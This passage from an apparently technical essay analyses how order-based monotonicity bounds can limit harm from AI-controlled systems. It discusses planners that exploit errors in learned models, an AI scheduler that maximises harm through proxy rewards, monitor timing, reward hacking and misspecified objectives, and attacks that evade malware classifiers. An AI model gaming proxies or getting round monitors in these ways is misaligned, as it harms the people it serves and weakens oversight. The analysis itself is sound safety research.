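Finally, the AI can leave the region where the signs were checked. The reservoir network from the section on learned models had an extra unit that was off during training and gave the network a slope of $-2$ above 2.2 metres. With an upper reservoir at 3 metres, the network predicts that only 0.1 metres will reach the lower one, whereas it would predict 2.5 without the extra unit. Because of this error, a planner that maximizes upstream storage without flooding the lower reservoir would choose the 3-metre level.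 In general, a planner that searches a learned model for low predicted harm tends to choose states where the model underestimates harm, and these are often states with no training data.

### When the policy changes

Some bounds apply to an AI's policy and its environment combined into one model. In their second paper, Angeli and Sontag prove that this combined model is monotone if the environment is monotone with respect to its inputs and a higher state never leads the policy to choose a lower input. Many sensible policies don't meet the second condition, because a safety controller usually lowers the input when a level rises.

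Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be the depths above normal in the two tanks. A valve drains the first tank at $k$ times the excess in the second, and it stays shut if the second is at or below normal. While the second tank is above normal,

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - k)x_2 - x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

If $k \le 1$, the model is monotone for the componentwise order. If $k > 1$, the eigenvalues $-1 \pm i\sqrt{k-1}$ are not real, so the model is not monotone for any cone.

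Suppose engineers prove monotonicity for $k = 0.5$, and an update to the AI then raises $k$ to 2. The new policy drains more water and looks safer. If the engineers still rely on the order and simulate the new policy from $(1, 1)$, they find an excess of 0.24 metres in the first tank after half an hour. But the lower start $(1, 0)$ leads to an excess of 0.53 metres, because the second tank starts with less water and the valve therefore opens less.

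Even if the model is still monotone under the new policy, the old bounding run no longer applies, because it covers only the old policy. Any change to an AI's weights can change its policy, so this kind of bound needs a new proof after every round of training.

A bound that allows every input within known limits doesn't need a new proof when the policy changes. This valve can only drain, so the highest input is zero, and with the valve shut the run from $(1, 1)$ stays at $(1, 1)$. Neither tank can therefore rise more than 1 metre above normal from any start below $(1, 1)$, whatever the policy. However, a good controller doesn't tighten the bound. Here it stays at 1 metre even though the water actually drains away.

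### Ten cells and a total

Suppose ten storage cells hold a total load of 10 units. Each load decays according to $\dot{x}_i = -x_i$, with time in hours, and the harm is $\sum x_i^2$. The model is monotone for the componentwise order, and the harm increases with each load because no load is negative.

If the engineers use the even spread, with 1 unit in each cell, as their bounding state, they get a bound of $10e^{-2t}$, which starts at 10. The bound holds for every state with at most 1 unit in each cell. But the even spread is the only such state with a total of 10, because different states with equal totals are incomparable.

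If an AI now schedules the load, with a reward for each idle cell and a limit only on the total, its best plan is to put all 10 units in one cell, which causes a harm of 100. The AI doesn't need to aim for harm, because the most harmful state here happens to earn the highest reward.

Random tests would almost never find this state. If every division of the load is equally likely, the average harm is about 18, and the chance that some cell holds at least 9 units is

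$$10 \times 0.1^9 = 10^{-8},$$

or one in 100 million. The early stages of the move are also hard to notice. Moving $\delta$ units from one cell to another raises the harm from 10 to only $10 + 2\delta^2$, so after a move of 0.1 units the harm is 10.02.

The common upper bound of all states that total 10 units has 10 units in every cell. Its harm is 1,000, which is a sound bound but ten times the true maximum. Limiting the overshoot to 10% with a staircase of bounding states would take at least a billion runs, so other remedies are more practical.

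If each cell is limited to 2 units, the bounding state has 2 units in every cell and a harm of 40. The true maximum for a total of 10 units is 20, reached when five cells hold 2 units each. A stricter limit lowers the bound but leaves the AI less freedom, and a limit of 1 unit forces an even spread. The operator also has to enforce ten limits instead of one.

Majorization ranks states by how concentrated they are, and the model preserves this order because the cells decay at the same rate. Among states with the same total, the one with everything in a single cell ranks highest, which gives a bound of 100. This bound is exact. If each cell is limited to 2 units, the highest state is five full cells, and the bound falls to 20, which is also exact.

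| Limits | Order | Bounding state | Bound on initial harm | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 10 | Componentwise | 10 in every cell | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total of 10 | Concentration | 10 in one cell | 100 | 100 |
| Total of 10, at most 2 per cell | Componentwise | 2 in every cell | 40 | 20 |
| Total of 10, at most 2 per cell | Concentration | 2 in each of five cells | 20 | 20 |

Concentration works only if the cells are interchangeable. If one cell decays at half the usual rate, the order still ranks a full slow cell and a full fast cell equally, but after an hour the slow cell causes a harm of 37 and the fast one causes 14.

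**Refining the specification.** The operator can replace the limit on the total by more detailed limits. If $m$ equal groups of cells each hold $10/m$ units, the worst case puts each group's load in one cell, and the harm is

$$m \times (10/m)^2 = 100/m.$$

Two groups halve the maximum harm, and five pairs reduce it to 20. The subtotals lower the true maximum, but states with the same subtotals are still incomparable, so the even spread is still not a valid bounding state. Measuring subtotals also requires more sensors. Limiting $\sum x_i^2$ directly would be more precise still, but the operator would have to measure every cell and know the correct harm function.

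**Monitoring the covered set.** A monitor can check whether any cell is close to its limit and, if so, hand control to a safe fallback. If the AI can move 4 units an hour and the monitor takes a reading every 15 minutes, a cell can gain 1 unit between readings. To keep every cell at or below 2 units, the alarm threshold has to be 1 unit, and only the even spread stays within it. With a reading every 3 minutes, the threshold can be 1.8 units. These figures assume that the fallback acts instantly and that the AI cannot alter the readings.

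If the AI can keep moving load during the run, the model needs inputs for those transfers. A transfer raises one cell and lowers another, so in the componentwise order it is neither higher nor lower than no transfer. A sound bound in that order has to let every cell receive load while none sends any away. At 4 units an hour, the bounding run settles with 4 units in every cell and a harm of 160, although the real load decays to nothing. Concentration gives a much better bound. Transfers don't change the total load, which is $10e^{-t}$, so the harm is always at most $100e^{-2t}$.

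### What monotonicity allows among incomparable states

If an AI moves the system among incomparable states, monotonicity generally does little to limit what happens next. *On the differential equations of species in competition* (Smale, 1976) showed that the usual equations for competing species are compatible with any dynamical behaviour if there are enough species. In such models, an increase in one species can only slow the growth of the others. *Birkhoff Center and Statistical Behavior of Competitive Dynamical Systems* (Sheng, Wang and Zhang, 2023) explains that a competitive model preserves its order when time runs backwards, so reversing time turns Smale's example into a monotone model.

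The construction starts with any smooth motion on the plane of states whose total is zero, where each variable is a deviation from its normal value. It then adds $J$ times the total to the rate of change of every variable. This doesn't change the motion on the plane, where the total is zero, but it raises every off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian by $J$. If the derivatives of the original motion are bounded, a large enough $J$ makes all these entries positive, so the model is monotone.

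For example, these equations rotate the state around the line where all three variables are equal:

$$\dot{x} = z - y, \qquad \dot{y} = x - z, \qquad \dot{z} = y - x.$$

Each variable has a negative effect on one of the others. Adding the total $x + y + z$ to each rate gives

$$\dot{x} = x + 2z, \qquad \dot{y} = 2x + y, \qquad \dot{z} = 2y + z.$$

No variable now has a negative effect on another, so the model is monotone for the componentwise order. But any state whose variables sum to zero still moves in a circle, returning to its starting point every 3.6 units of time. With more variables, the same method can produce chaotic motion among the states that sum to zero.

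In this version, states off the plane diverge because their total grows as $e^{3t}$. *On a Smale Theorem and Nonhomogeneous Equilibria in Cooperative Systems* (Enciso, 2007) removes this divergence. It proves that any sufficiently smooth motion on a bounded part of the plane fits inside a monotone model in which every trajectory that starts off the plane converges to one of two resting states, depending on the sign of its initial total. We therefore cannot infer anything about the motion on the plane from the fact that nearly all trajectories converge.

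For step-by-step models on a finite grid, *Analogues of the Smale and Hirsch Theorems* (2007) calls the corresponding result trivially true. Suppose ten cells each hold a whole number of units from 0 to 10. A model can use any rule that maps each of the 92,378 states with a total of 10 to another of them. It maps every state with a lower total to the empty state, and every state with a higher total to the state with 10 units in every cell. If one state is below a different state, its total is lower, and checking the cases shows that their successors are still in order. The model is therefore monotone, even though its behaviour on the 92,378 states is arbitrary.

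### One dimension less

Hirsch proved that monotonicity imposes some structure on a trajectory's limit set, which consists of the states that the trajectory keeps returning to, or arbitrarily close to. According to Sheng and colleagues, Hirsch showed that no two states in the limit set of a competitive model's trajectory are comparable. *Monotone Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Hirsch and Smith (2006), covers the same property for monotone models.

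To prove this for a repeating cycle, suppose that a state $x$ on the cycle is below the state $x'$ that the model reaches from $x$ after time $s$. Because the model preserves the order, the state at time $2s$ is above $x'$, the state at time $3s$ is above that one, and so on. Because the cycle repeats, some of these later states return to $x$ or come arbitrarily close to it. They are all above $x'$ and the cone is closed, so $x$ is above $x'$ too. Therefore $x$ and $x'$ are the same state.

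A set of incomparable states has, in effect, one dimension less than the whole space. If we fix a direction in the interior of the cone, any two different states on a line in that direction are comparable, so each such line contains at most one state of the set. Projecting along this direction therefore maps the set into a space with $n - 1$ dimensions without merging any two states. Hirsch's result thus means that the long-run behaviour of a competitive model with $n$ variables is no more complicated than that of a general model with $n - 1$.

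This is a strong restriction if $n$ is 3. Sheng and colleagues prove that, if some bounded set attracts all trajectories, strongly competitive models with three variables have zero topological entropy, which rules out chaos in the usual sense. But for ten cells the restriction leaves nine dimensions, more than enough for complicated behaviour.

### Is such behaviour stable?

Hirsch proved a theorem that is a good reply to Smale's construction. It covers strongly monotone models, in which any two different ordered starts become strictly ordered at once, so that under the componentwise order every coordinate of the higher run is strictly larger. In these models, the starts with bounded trajectories that never settle towards the resting states have measure zero, so a start chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them. Takáč's *Domains of Attraction of Generic ω-Limit Sets for Strongly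 Monotone Semiflows* shows that the starts from which the behaviour can be unstable with respect to the order lie on at most countably many surfaces with one dimension less than the space. Angeli and Sontag add that strictly monotone models have no stable repeating cycles.

Similar results exist for models that move in steps. *Chain Transitive Sets for Smooth Strongly Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2012) cites a theorem of Tereščák that typical starting states lead to cycles that repeat after a fixed number of steps. *On the nonchaotic nature of monotone dynamical systems* (2019) shows that monotone maps have no chaotic attracting sets in the spaces it considers.

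The rotating model turns forever on the plane, but an error of one millionth in the total grows to 1 in 4.6 units of time, a little more than one turn. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Jiang, Sheng and Wang, 2024) shows that when small random noise is added to a strongly monotone model that satisfies some technical conditions, the long-run distribution concentrates on stable resting states as the noise shrinks to zero. A tiny upward push is enough to move the model away from a set of incomparable states where the motion keeps recurring, because monotonicity then carries it to a higher attractor. Large-deviation theory measures how hard the noise must push the model to leave such a set, and the paper shows that this measure is zero.

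An operator shouldn't rely on these results to limit harm, because they describe where most trajectories end up, not the harm along the way. The ten cells also settle to zero, but the initial harm is still 100. The cells aren't strongly monotone either, since raising the load in one has no effect on the others.

A conservation law gives a more useful restriction. If a componentwise monotone model keeps the total of its coordinates fixed, the sum $\sum |x_i - y_i|$ of the differences between two runs never grows, even if the runs are incomparable. As in the previous section, a run started from the larger value in each coordinate stays above both runs. Its total is fixed, so $\sum \max(x_i, y_i)$ can't rise. The sum of the differences is twice this quantity minus the two runs' fixed totals, so it can't rise either. The restriction doesn't apply to Smale's construction, where the total can grow.

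### How feedback can sustain it

The instability results assume that nothing steers the model back to the plane, but a controller can do exactly that. In the rotating example, let the controller subtract $k$ times the total from the rate of each variable. The total then obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x + y + z) = 3(1 - k)(x + y + z),$$

so it shrinks to zero if $k > 1$. The controller doesn't affect the motion on the plane. Every trajectory now approaches the plane, and nearly all of them keep circling there for ever.

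With $k = 2$, the combined equations are

$$\dot{x} = -x - 2y, \qquad \dot{y} = -y - 2z, \qquad \dot{z} = -2x - z.$$

The variables now suppress one another, as in Smale's original competitive models. For any $k > 1$, the eigenvalues with the largest real part are not real, so the combined model preserves no cone.

This controller measures only the total and pushes every variable equally. It could be an ordinary safety measure for keeping a total on target. In Enciso's models, too, a controller that holds the total at zero would preserve whatever motion the plane contains. Jiang and colleagues consider random noise but not such feedback.

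A strongly monotone model has no stable cycle, so a controller can make a cycle stable only if the combined model of the environment and controller is not strongly monotone. Engineers can therefore rule out stable cycles by proving that the combined model is strongly monotone. As with the valve, they need a new proof if the policy changes.

### Objectives that leave something out

The ten cells are a small case of a general AI safety problem, in which an AI optimizes an objective that omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person whose utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases strictly with every attribute.

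The states where $C(s) = 0$ form an antichain, because if one were below another, its value of $C$ would be lower. Once the robot has used up all the resources, it can therefore only move among incomparable states or give resources up. The person's utility respects the componentwise order, but this does not constrain how it changes along an antichain.

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

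This may not be bad for the person, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Then completely optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, there is some proxy that can be optimized along some path without this happening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the assumption holds, under some further conditions, when extra amounts of each attribute become less and less valuable relative to the resources they use.

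One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can be negative, that the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, and that its proxy is the sum of the first two attributes. As the system shifts resources to those two, utility rises from 16 to 20 at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and then falls to 14.1 at $(7.07, 7.07, 0, 0)$. An operator who stopped checking when utility reached 20 would conclude that the proxy worked.

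Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep the attributes missing from the proxy constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. But it is hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes fixed. The second is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot makes the worst possible moves, the person can guarantee no better than a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. If the robot wastes no resources, the person can guarantee some improvement by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the updates keep up with the robot's changes to the world, just as the monitor in the ten-cell example has to be fast enough.

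### Rankings of policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. It addresses the more general question of when two reward functions are hackable, meaning that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, improving a policy according to the proxy can never make it worse according to the true reward.

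Each reward function assigns every policy a single value, and a proxy is unhackable if it and the true reward never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. If the proxy also gives equal values to any two policies with equal true value, its value is a non-decreasing, or order-preserving, function of the true value. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification if it also gives equal values to some policies whose true values differ.

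Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, two unhackable reward functions must rank the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with early visits counting more. The ranking is therefore a half-space order, whose dual is a single ray, so the only other weighted sums consistent with it are constants and positive multiples of the original sum.

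Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the set of policies. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each clean room among the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. If it can also choose at random, one possible policy is to clean only the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise clean nothing, which has a value of 0.5 under both reward functions. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is now hackable.

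The theorem still holds if we allow only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently, apart from trivial cases.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if the optimizer would never find that policy. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

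### Malware detectors that ignore padding

Monotone malware classifiers show what an order can guarantee against attackers who look for gaps. A malware classifier scores each file based on its features, such as the system functions it calls, and flags the file if the score is high enough. Attackers can fool many classifiers by adding harmless content, because these classifiers have learned to treat some features as signs of a legitimate program.

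A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature is added. If the classifier flags a file, it also flags every file that contains the same features and more, so an attacker cannot evade detection by padding a flagged file. This holds however the attacker chose the additions, as with the comparison result for inputs.

The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or replace features. Someone who rewrites the malicious part of a program to call different functions produces a file that is incomparable with the original, and the classifier may miss it. Monotonicity also doesn't ensure that the classifier flags the original file. The guarantee also requires features that don't decrease when an attacker adds content. Adding data to a file can't reduce the number of suspicious calls it contains, but it can reduce the proportion of the file that is suspicious. An attacker may therefore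 evade a classifier that uses the proportion by padding the file, even if the classifier's score is monotone in that feature.

This protection may reduce accuracy on ordinary files. A monotone classifier cannot lower a score in response to evidence that a file is legitimate, so it may raise more false alarms or, with a higher threshold, miss more malware. Designers have to decide whether padding attacks are likely enough to justify that loss.
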